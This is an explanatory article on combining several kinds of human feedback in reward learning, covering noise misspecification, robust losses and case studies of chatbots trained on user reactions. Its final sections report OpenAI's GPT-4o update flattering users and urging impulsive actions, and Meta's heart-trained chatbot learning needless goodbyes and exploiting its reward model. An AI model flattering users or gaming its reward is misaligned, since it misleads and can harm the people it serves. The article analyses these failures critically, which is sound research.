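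Conversion can also discard information. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* treats a demonstration as better than a randomly chosen piece of behaviour. If the parcel robot's owner demonstrates the side street and the random alternative is the market square, the pair shows only that c is above 0.5. The conversion loses the upper limit of 2.5, which came from the owner's decision not to take the ring path.

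Ratings suffer too, because equal scores hide small preferences. Wang and colleagues converted ratings into comparisons in early experiments and found the results lacklustre.

### Averaging separate reward models

Averaging several reward models gives the most influence to the model with the widest range of scores. This is one reason joint inference beat plain averaging in the MAVRL experiments. Before averaging, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* puts each model's scores on a common scale by subtracting their running mean and dividing by their running standard deviation.

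Dividing each channel's rewards by their standard deviation puts the channels on a common scale, but it also removes information about how reliable the annotators were. When a reward model is trained on comparisons, more reliable annotators produce larger reward gaps. If annotators pick the better of two options 95% of the time, the learned gap between the options is about three units. If they do so only 73% of the time, the gap is one unit. The smaller gaps would rightly give unreliable annotators less influence on the average, but dividing by the standard deviation gives careful and careless annotators equal influence.

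The paper tested averaging on simulated feedback from six channels: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which give a score to a whole group of similar situations), and comparisons between two such groups. The demonstrations and corrections came from fully trained policies, and everything else came from the true reward. Each channel had 10,000 pieces of feedback.

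The researchers first tested each channel alone in ten environments: six where a simulated body learns to run, hop or swim, one with a robot arm, and three with traffic. Several channels matched or beat ordinary comparisons. Descriptions generally did best, but demonstrations did better in the swimming task, so the best channel varied with the task even though the feedback in these runs contained no errors.

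Averaging all six reward models had mixed results. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged body learns to run, the average matched the best single channel. A designer who didn't know which channel was best might therefore accept averaging, since it removed the risk of picking a bad one. In Walker2d, where a two-legged body learns to walk, the average did no better than the typical single channel, and sometimes worse, so it didn't offer the same protection.

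The researchers also tried giving more weight to reward models that were more certain. Each reward model contained four overlapping sub-models, and its prediction was weighted by one over the standard deviation of their outputs. The average was still not reliable across both tasks. Disagreement among sub-models mostly shows where a channel has too little data. It reveals little about how often people make mistakes and can't detect a bias that all the data share. In the robot example, data from the 10,000 customers would produce four sub-models that agree closely, all with c too low.

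The method also penalizes noisy models less than the standard one-over-variance rule does. If one model has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 2, the standard rule gives them 80% and 20% of the weight, while this method gives them 67% and 33%.

In a preliminary experiment on an earlier version of HalfCheetah, the researchers averaged different sets of two, three and four channels, and got better results when they left out corrections, the weakest channel on its own. Every pair without corrections scored higher than either of its members alone, and sets of three also improved markedly without them. Leaving a channel out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the result shows that equal weights were a poor choice. But the researchers could tell that corrections were the cause only because the simulation reported the true reward.

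### Tuning against a test

The best argument for hand mixing is that a designer can rely less on a channel without understanding why it is unreliable. A loss weight is one number that the designer can change in a line of code, with no theory of how people make mistakes. If a lower weight on customer ratings makes the parcel robot behave better in a trusted test, the designer can keep it without knowing whether the ratings were noisy, biased or on an awkward scale. A probability model does depend on a theory of human error, and if that theory is wrong, the model isn't checked against a trusted test unless someone adds one.

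Testing also accounts for differences that a formula might miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the strength multiplier has a looser justification than the margin, which specifies how far apart two rewards should be. The multiplier still scored higher, and a designer would have had to try both to find that out.

However, whatever supplies the test becomes the most trusted channel, and a tuned weight can't be more trustworthy than the test used to set it. When Ahrabian and colleagues chose merging weights to match held-out comparisons, any bias in those comparisons could pass into the ratings model. For the parcel robot, the designer could hold back some judgements from people who watched whole deliveries and use them to set the weight on the customers' ratings. But the designer would then have to detect the customers' bias from the gap between the two channels, and Oberst and colleagues showed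 that this gap is hard to measure when there are few careful judgements.

The choice of test also matters. Reward model accuracy is the obvious measure because checking it doesn't require training a policy, but the weights that score best on it may not be the best for training. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the resulting policy performed. In Humanoid, where a simulated person learns to walk, policies came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated poorly with the true reward. In Ant, a four-legged task, policies were disappointing even when the learned reward closely matched the true one.

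Testing the policy itself is more informative but soon takes a lot of computing time. With six channels, a designer who fixes one weight and tries five values for each of the others has 3,125 combinations to test. The paper estimates about an hour per training run for its locomotion tasks, so a full search would take one machine more than four months. Each run takes far more computation for a large language model, so designers try a few settings and keep the best.

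A tuned weight also goes out of date. If the losses are sums over all the feedback, collecting twice as many comparisons doubles their influence, so the old weight on the ratings becomes too low. Averaging the loss within each channel, as MAVRL does, avoids this problem. A longer rating scale, a new group of annotators or a policy that now performs better than its demonstrator can also require new weights, and the same applies when a company sets reward weights for a deployed chatbot. The designer has to run the test again after each such change, because there is no way to tell from the old weight alone whether it is still right.

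## What happens when a channel's noise is misjudged?

A wrong β does little lasting harm when one channel covers everything the person cares about, but when different channels cover different features, it can permanently distort the trade-off between those features.

### How a wrong β distorts a trade-off

Suppose the parcel robot's reward model has two unknown weights, one on minutes saved (speed) and one on close passes avoided (safety). Both true weights are 1, so the owner would accept a one-minute delay to avoid one close pass. The designer has unlimited comparisons and assumes a β of 1 throughout.

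Liu and colleagues describe fitting a reward model to comparisons as a logistic regression on the differences between the options' features. This regression can recover only the product of β and each weight. If the people comparing speed have a true β of 0.5 and the true weight on speed is 1, the product is 0.5, and a designer who assumes a β of 1 will conclude that the weight is 0.5.

| Who gives the comparisons | Estimated speed weight | Estimated safety weight | Delay accepted per close pass | Robot's route |
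| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One group judging both features, β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 minute | Side street |
| Speed group with β = 0.5, safety group with β = 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 minutes | Ring path |
| Speed group with β = 2, safety group with β = 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 15 seconds | Market square |

With one group, the error halves the weights on both safety and speed, so the robot still takes the best route. With two groups, safety can look four times as important as speed, or a quarter as important, even though the owner values them equally. More data would make the estimated ratio of safety to speed more precise but wouldn't correct it. The estimated trade-off is distorted only by the ratio between the two groups' errors, so a designer who overestimates both groups' β by the same factor still gets the right trade-off.

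In earlier examples, a wrong β changed the estimate of c even with one channel, because the designer had fixed the value of a minute in advance. Here the error can change the overall scale instead. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for demonstrations. If people follow the exponential choice formula, a wrong β still leaves every policy correctly ranked. But the proof assumes we know exactly how the person behaves in every situation. With only a few demonstrations, overestimating β can still do harm, as Ghosal and colleagues found.

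The overall scale of the rewards matters for chatbots. Liu and colleagues explain that training usually subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving that penalty, so a designer who underestimates β may get a policy that exploits the reward model's mistakes more aggressively.

### MAVRL with corrupted feedback

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL with wrong noise settings by making the simulated feedback much less reliable, one channel at a time, and leaving the settings unchanged. The corrupted comparisons had a β of 0.01, which is close to coin-flipping, while MAVRL's setting was 5. The corrupted demonstration had a β of 0.1, while the setting was 10. The ratings had extra noise that the settings didn't account for, and the simulated supervisors were one-twentieth as ready to press stop as the settings implied. In each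 of the three grid worlds, MAVRL again received one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

| Corrupted channel | Grid with cliffs | Grid with sparse rewards | Grid with traps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Comparisons | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
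| Demonstration | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

When comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable, MAVRL kept at least 90% of its original score. With a bad demonstration, it kept 38% in the cliff grid and 50% in the sparse grid, about the same as when all four channels were corrupted. In the trap grid, it kept 77% with a bad demonstration and 56% with all four corrupted, so the other channels were still helping, although Baur and colleagues say the same pattern holds there.

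Each test had only ten runs. The standard errors for the sparse grid match runs that either succeeded or failed completely, so scores of 50 and 90 probably mean five and nine successes, a gap that chance could produce. But the gap in the cliff grid is about three standard errors, so the overall pattern is probably real.

The loss of a good demonstration doesn't explain the drop. Using only reliable comparisons and ratings, MAVRL had scored 91.9 with cliffs, 82.3 with sparse rewards and 90.0 with traps. Its scores with a bad demonstration were well below these, even though it also had the stops. Discarding the bad demonstration would probably have been much better than trusting it.

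### Why one bad demonstration did so much damage

The errors in 64 randomly answered comparisons mostly cancel out, but MAVRL had only one demonstration, so there were no others to offset its errors. MAVRL also averages the evidence within each channel, which gave that demonstration as much weight as all 64 comparisons combined.

The assumed β values made this worse. For demonstrations, MAVRL uses a β of 10, which makes the best move about 22,000 times as likely as one that gives up one unit of future reward. For comparisons, it uses a β of 5 and averages the reward per step over ten-step clips, so a clip that is better by one unit in total is favored by odds of only 1.6 to 1. A one-unit mistake therefore counts 20 times as much in a demonstration as in a comparison, measured in log-likelihood. Training has to change the reward estimates a great deal to make a random walk look deliberate.

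A wrong comparison misranks only two options, but Larian and colleagues note that a demonstration with a very high β ranks one path against every alternative.

The corruptions were not equally severe, which complicates comparing the channels. A supervisor who is slow to press stop still tends to press it after a mistake, so the corrupted stops kept some information. Baur and colleagues also didn't vary the number of demonstrations in this test. Several independent random walks would contradict each other and might do less damage than one. But real demonstrators' mistakes are often correlated, so extra demonstrations from the same person may not help as much.

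### Small errors in the model of the person

MAVRL's test used very large errors in β. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that even a small error, not necessarily in β, can do almost unlimited harm when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles.

Suppose that owners who don't care about pedestrians tend to steer at almost exactly 12.37 degrees at one corner, and that the robot's model doesn't include this habit. The model still predicts these owners' steering almost perfectly overall, because the habit involves only a very narrow range of angles. But if the only recorded drive uses 12.37 degrees, the robot will interpret it as a normal, careful turn, when a model that included the habit would have led it to infer that the owner doesn't care about pedestrians.

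Hong and colleagues point out that their proof places the person's quirks at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen in practice. They also prove a more reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/k) × average mismatch between the person and the model

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Halving the mismatch halves the limit on the squared error, which reduces the limit on the typical error by about 29%. The number k measures how sharply an action's probability changes as the reward weights move away from their best-fitting values.

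The result requires behaviour to respond to the reward in an orderly way. For example, an owner who starts avoiding the market square as c rises shouldn't start preferring it again as c rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails, but they expect the condition to hold for many natural biases.

Their experiments supported the more optimistic result. In grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning. Smaller mismatches consistently went with smaller reward errors. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, many of whom misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, its estimate of the pad's location steadily improved. But each experiment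 estimated only one unknown number, so none could reveal a distorted trade-off between two features.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure error by how differently two reward functions rank policies. They object to using the distance between reward weights. Multiplying every weight by 100 produces a large distance but doesn't change how policies are ranked, while two sets of tiny weights with opposite signs are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

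They prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee a small error by that measure, even when it predicts behaviour almost perfectly. One reason is that two people with weak and opposite preferences behave almost identically, so a slight misreading of someone's behaviour can lead to inferring the opposite preference.

They also find that errors in some other settings do much more harm than errors in β. Even a small error in the discount rate, which measures how much less people value later rewards, can ruin the estimate. A designer can move reward from one moment to another so that the changes cancel exactly at one discount rate and don't affect behaviour. At a slightly different rate the changes no longer cancel, and if they are large, the remainder can outweigh the true reward.

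These are worst cases over every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate suggest that considering fewer reward functions might avoid some of them, provided the true one is still included. Assuming that people make no mistakes is riskier still. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that assumption tolerates no error in the model of the person, while the exponential formula tolerates many kinds.

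### Options the person never had

A designer can have the right β and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing between, as with the owner who doesn't know the side street exists. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) tested how much harm this error does.

The researchers simulated this kind of error with demonstrations in four grid worlds containing lava. The simulated person always picked the best path from their own list, while the robot assumed a different list. When both lists included the best path overall, average regret was close to zero. When only the robot's list included it, regret averaged 0.23 if the robot's list also contained all of the person's real options, and 2.06 if it left some out, with a worst case of 24.7.

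The worst cases occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose roadworks leave the parcel robot's owner with two routes, one taking 12 minutes with five close passes and the other taking 15 minutes with six. The owner sensibly takes the first. The robot's list omits the 15-minute route but still includes the side street and the ring path, which are quicker and safer than the owner's route but closed by the roadworks. The drive therefore looks like evidence that the owner enjoys delays, close passes or both. Lowering β would weaken this conclusion but not reverse it.

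Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a longer list when in doubt, because leaving out real options led to the worst results. The drawback is that a longer list may include options the person doesn't know about. The evidence is also thin, since the researchers tested 24 cases of each kind with mostly random lists. The median regret was zero for every kind, and a few extreme cases produced the high average.

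Another reason to be cautious with demonstrations is that the designer may be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. In a comparison, the designer knows the options because the person is shown both.

### When irrational behaviour is informative

Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's goals than perfectly rational behaviour, if the designer models the bias correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from perfect rationality in small random environments. Seven of the eight could make the true reward function easier to identify than perfect rationality did, given 30 steps of behaviour to learn from.

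Their driving example shows why. A simulated driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much they valued speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four produced much the same merge between two cars. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, it merged normally in most cases but went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough. The far-sighted driving carried less than 0.01 bits of information about the reward function, while the short-sighted driving carried 1.0 bit out of a possible 2.

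This only helps if the program models the short-sightedness. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as merely noisy, with a β of 10, the results could be worse than ignoring their behaviour. A lower β might have limited the damage. In many cases, modelling the right type of bias worked much better than modelling only noise, even when the assumed strength of the bias was wrong. A designer who suspects that demonstrators are short-sighted may therefore gain more from a rough model of short-sightedness than from a precise estimate of β.

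### Tempering, capping and allowing for outliers

Tempering means raising a channel's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, so that each piece of feedback counts as a fraction of a piece. This makes sense when several pieces share one error. It could also have limited the damage in MAVRL's test, where raising the demonstration's likelihood to the power of 1/20 would make a one-unit mistake count as much in a demonstration as in a comparison. But it would weaken good demonstrations just as much, and demonstrations were the best single channel in the sparse grid.

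Tempering increases the uncertainty about each weight but leaves the best-fitting values at 0.5 and 2, so the trade-off between speed and safety stays distorted. A fixed power also stops protecting against a biased channel once there is enough extra data to outweigh it.

Another remedy limits how far any single comparison can move the model. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add an error term δ to each comparison:

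probability of the person's choice = F(reward of chosen option − reward of rejected option + δ)

F is the logistic function, as in the rating formula. With a positive δ, the model can treat a surprising choice as a one-off error instead of changing the rewards. Training adds a penalty of λ for each unit of δ, so δ stays at zero for most comparisons. The equations imply that a comparison's pull on the rewards can never exceed λ. With λ at 0.5, a choice that contradicts the model by five units has a pull of 0.5 instead of 0.99.

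Bukharin and colleagues prove that a reward learned from data with some wrong answers can be as accurate as one learned from clean data, provided that the share of wrong answers keeps shrinking as the dataset grows. The guarantee doesn't cover a channel whose error rate stays at 10%.

In their experiments, the method beat standard training on three simulated robot tasks under three kinds of noise. It also improved Llama 2 7B on dialogue and summarisation without added noise. The researchers take this second result as a sign that the datasets already contained some wrong labels, though limiting each comparison's influence might also help by preventing overfitting.

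A cap barely corrects the trade-off, however. If all the robot's comparisons involve a difference of one minute or one close pass, a λ of 0.5 changes the estimated weights on speed and safety from 0.5 and 2 to 0.83 and 2.62, so safety still looks 3.2 times as important as speed, down from 4 times. Assuming that 10% of answers are random, as Ibarz and colleagues did, makes the distortion slightly worse, raising the ratio to 4.5. Most of the safety group's few mistakes are then treated as random answers, which increases the estimated weight on safety. Both remedies suit a channel with occasional bad answers, but here the designer has misjudged how reliable each whole group is.

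### Treating β as unknown

A designer can estimate β along with the reward function instead of fixing β in advance. Baur and colleagues say MAVRL could do this, but they did not test this use.

Estimating β along with the rewards might well have helped with the bad demonstration. Suppose a random ten-step walk includes five moves that each give up one unit of reward, according to the other channels. Its log-likelihood is −50 or lower at a β of 10, but about −16 at a β of 0, when all five possible moves in the grid are equally likely. The estimate would therefore strongly favor the low β, and the demonstration would be mostly ignored. However, a flexible reward model might change the rewards to fit the walk instead, so the other channels have to be informative enough to prevent that.

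Estimating β doesn't correct the distorted trade-off if one group judges only speed and the other only safety. The data determine only the product of β and the weight, which is 0.5 for speed and 2 for safety. Equal weights with unequal β values fit these products exactly as well as unequal weights with equal β values, so the choice between them would depend on the designer's prior assumptions.

The designer can solve this by having the groups judge some of the same things. If the safety group also compares trips that differ in speed, its product will be 2 for both features. The two features must then have equal weights, since the same people with the same β judged both. The speed group's product of 0.5 therefore means it is a quarter as reliable as the safety group. This assumes that the safety group is equally reliable on both features, which the designer would need to check.

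A more ambitious approach is to learn a person's biases instead of specifying them in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with neural networks in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. According to Chan and colleagues, the benefit was very limited, which Shah and colleagues attributed to the networks planning less reliably than an exact method.

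### Checking one channel against another

A designer can also fit the reward model to one channel and test whether it predicts another. If comparisons imply that c is 1.5 and the owner's β for driving is 1, the owner should drive through the market square about 3.5% of the time. If the owner does so in five of ten deliveries, something is wrong, because that result has a probability of less than 1 in 80,000 under the model. The owner may be a worse driver than the designer thought, the comparisons may be misleading, or the side street may have been closed.

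Like estimating β, this check needs channels that overlap. Asking people about a few direct trade-offs can provide that overlap. The distorted model with weights of 0.5 and 2 predicts that people will choose avoiding a close pass over saving a minute 82% of the time. People who value the two equally will do so half the time. In 20 such comparisons, the model predicts about 16 choices for safety and the designer would see about 10, a difference that is usually large enough to expose the error.

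Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, explain that multiplying the likelihoods from conflicting sources is a mistake if one of the models is wrong. When two confident sources disagree, every candidate reward function is very unlikely according to at least one of them, so the combined result can be meaningless. Krasheninnikov et al. recommend keeping a wide range of possible reward functions under consideration instead.

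In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice tells an assistant that she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually booked the cheapest. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Weighting money and time equally would select the $2 flight, which neither her request nor her past bookings support. They would have the assistant treat any of the four as possibly the one she wants and ask her before booking.

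Their own method looks for reward functions that explain behaviour in between what the two sources recommend. They tested it only in a toy environment, where every method had to trade caution against usefulness. An assistant that considers too many possibilities may do nothing but ask questions. The method also gives little protection when both sources agree on something harmful.

A channel can also fail a consistency check on its own. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes pooled comparisons where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. The log-odds of the three choices add to 2.08, but under any reward function they must add to zero. Changing β would rescale the total without making it zero. This cycle can arise when different people want different things, even if each of them is consistent. But the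 check detects only inconsistency, so the customers who never see pedestrians would pass it.

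## What happened when chatbots were trained on user reactions?

Companies that run chatbots can collect thumbs and heart reactions from millions of people at almost no cost. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs reactions to one ChatGPT update and withdrew the update within days. Meta tested a reward based on heart reactions in a controlled experiment and published the weights it used.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

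On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users complained at once that it flattered them. When one user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, the chatbot said the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists more serious behaviour, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

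OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and the update's other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

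Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that the teams that investigated found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Neither account includes the weights, so outsiders can't tell how large the thumbs signal was or how much of the flattery it caused.

A company can weaken a signal's influence without changing its weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one. The new signal from users' thumbs ratings adds 0.6 points to the flattering reply, and a change to memory adds another 0.5, because flattery that mentions the user's life gets more thumbs-up ratings. Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, but with both, the flattering reply wins by 0.1. OpenAI says it often tests adjustments separately before combining them, and that each of the April changes had looked beneficial on its own. If the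 changes interacted like this, only a test of the combined model could have caught the problem.

### The review before release

OpenAI tested the combined model, and most of the results were good. Engineers had built many versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen users. Four employees told the Times that users preferred one version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. Picking the most popular version selected for user approval yet again.

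People who had spent time talking to the model had doubts about it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, with some testers saying the behaviour felt slightly off but nobody explicitly flagging sycophancy during hands-on testing. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call.

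OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, take testers' impressions more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. The restored version dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. The company kept the March version to preserve improvements in maths, science and coding. The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, although that count can't establish whether any one reward signal caused them.

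In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users missed GPT-4o's warmth. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 despite protests from its remaining fans. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users, or 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate, still used it daily. Neither people who protest nor people who click thumbs-up are a random sample of users, but some users evidently wanted the behavior others had complained about.

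### Meta's experiment with hearts

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply. About one reply in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' comparisons, scored helpfulness and safety.

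The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3 70B. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on hearts differed. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
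| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

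Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These figures are hard to interpret because a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, and adding a constant to every score would change the percentages. Win rates, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula, are easier to interpret. A gap of 0.25 points means that a typical reply from the version without hearts would beat one from the version with the highest weight about 56% of the time. Against the middle version, it would win 52% of the time. These losses are modest on average, but a few replies could be much worse.

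Helpfulness lost influence even though its weight stayed at 0.7. The researchers treated helpfulness, safety and hearts as separate tasks, each with its own prompts and reward model. If the weights determine each task's share of the training, helpfulness fell from 70% to 64% in the middle version and 54% in the last. OpenAI similarly said that new signals in its own update had diluted an old one. The separate prompts may also have made needless goodbyes easier to learn, because the helpfulness reward model didn't score replies to the hearts prompts.

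### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People often give a heart as they end a conversation. In Meta's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average reply. A satisfied user who is about to leave tends to prompt both the goodbye and the heart, so the goodbye didn't necessarily earn the heart. But the reward model learned the association, and training pushed the chatbot to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. In one example, a trained version answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, and in another, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

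The goodbyes probably explain little of the rise in hearts. If replies with "bye" get hearts at twice the average rate, increasing their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise the total by only about 2%, while Meta observed a 28% rise. A more cheerful tone is a likelier cause. Han and colleagues found this change in tone both by reading replies and by running a sentiment classifier.

It is less clear whether the new tone was an improvement. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may well want warmth. But the reward model was bad at telling factual replies from false ones, so it could easily have rewarded warm replies that were false.

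### Training and judging with the same channel

In both cases, the same kind of user reaction helped train the chatbot and evaluate it. OpenAI's A/B tests tracked thumbs ratings, users' side-by-side preferences, and usage, while Meta's test counted hearts. Flattery or cheerfulness that earns reactions during training will probably earn them in such a test too, and a larger test reduces the noise but not this bias.

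Meta had some reason to trust its reward model. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts, and the correlation can break down once training starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. It also shows only that the model predicts hearts, not that hearts measure satisfaction. Han and colleagues accept this limit and recommend using the score only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

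Meta found the problem through those separate checks. The helpfulness score fell as hearts rose, and researchers who read the replies noticed the goodbyes. OpenAI's testers raised a similar warning, but the company gave more weight to the user tests. Meta's experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once, while Meta changed only one weight.

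In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would heavily weight long-term satisfaction. That will help only if its measure of long-term satisfaction can detect flattery. Counting return visits may not detect it, since the flattering version had already done well on that measure.

Zhu and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of their mental health chatbot. When replies were chosen only for how likely users were to agree with them, the chatbot became sycophantic, but predicted return visits rose 95% as much as they did with a hand-weighted mix of 26 signals. The mix also covered signs of real progress, such as users gaining an insight, but a designer looking only at predicted return visits could hardly have told the two methods apart. In a live test with about 6,700 users per version, a chatbot trained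 on the mix raised the share of users who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points.

### Using reactions only to rank replies

Another team at Meta later decided against rewarding reactions directly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several reactions, including thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation, and found four biases:

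- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model undervalues asking.
- Thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can score well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
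- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the score of the latest reply.

When training the twelfth version, the team optimized too far for its reward model's scores. The reward model rated the new version's replies above the old one's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In the live test, the number of active users barely changed and engagement per user fell by 2.9%, although the drop may partly be chance. The team now aims for the reward model to favor the new version about 60% of the time and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

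User reactions still have a smaller role, alongside a main signal that comes from trained annotators. Nie and colleagues have the chatbot write several replies to the same message and use the predicted reactions as an extra score when choosing which to train on. Ranking limits the damage a biased score can do, because it can only select from replies the chatbot already writes. But the limit applies to each round, so small shifts can add up over many rounds.

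Zhu and colleagues compared direct reinforcement learning with training on ranked replies, using their 26-signal mix. Direct reinforcement learning more than doubled the length of replies, from 116 to 253 words, without adding much content. Simulated users also agreed less and disengaged more, the opposite of what the mix rewarded. Most of the ranking methods avoided the extra complaints that direct training caused, but one of them collapsed into repeating a filler word. Ranking therefore seems safer than direct reward, though a designer would still need to read the results.

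### Correcting for who reacts

Suppose a chatbot satisfies 800 of 1,000 users. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of the other 200 click thumbs-down, the log will contain 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so the chatbot will appear to satisfy only 29% of users. Dividing each count by its response rate recovers the true figures of 800 satisfied and 200 unsatisfied users.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) developed a version of this correction that groups conversations by topic and lets response rates vary between topics. They simulated users' clicks on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The plain average of the clicks was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method was off by 4 to 13 points when given rough information about response rates, but by 22 to 33 points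 without it, because many combinations of quality and response rate fit the same clicks.

The claim that an operator can get the necessary information from the feedback log seems optimistic. In the example, the log has 2.5 thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, but dissatisfied users were ten times as likely to click. The operator can't calculate the second ratio from the first without knowing how many users were satisfied, which is what the operator wants to find out. Asking a random sample of users directly would provide that number. The method also estimates average quality rather than training a chatbot, so its best use may be to make A/B tests fairer.

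Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, apply a related idea to training. Meta's heart model labelled every reply without a heart as a negative example, though most people who like a reply don't react to it. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates two probabilities for each reply: p, that the user liked it, and t, that the user would react to a reply they liked. When the user doesn't react:

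probability that the user liked the reply = p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

Suppose p, the probability that a user likes an answer, is 70% before we know whether they copied it. If users copy half of the factual answers they like, there is a 54% chance that they liked an answer they didn't copy. If they copy only 1% of the casual chat they like, that chance stays at about 70%, so the absence of a copy is almost no evidence of whether they liked it.

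In tests on three datasets with simulated reactions, ImplicitRM recovered the true labels better than a method that treated silence as dislike. On a safety dataset, it explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for the other method. A chatbot trained on ImplicitRM's scores also did better on three safety benchmarks.

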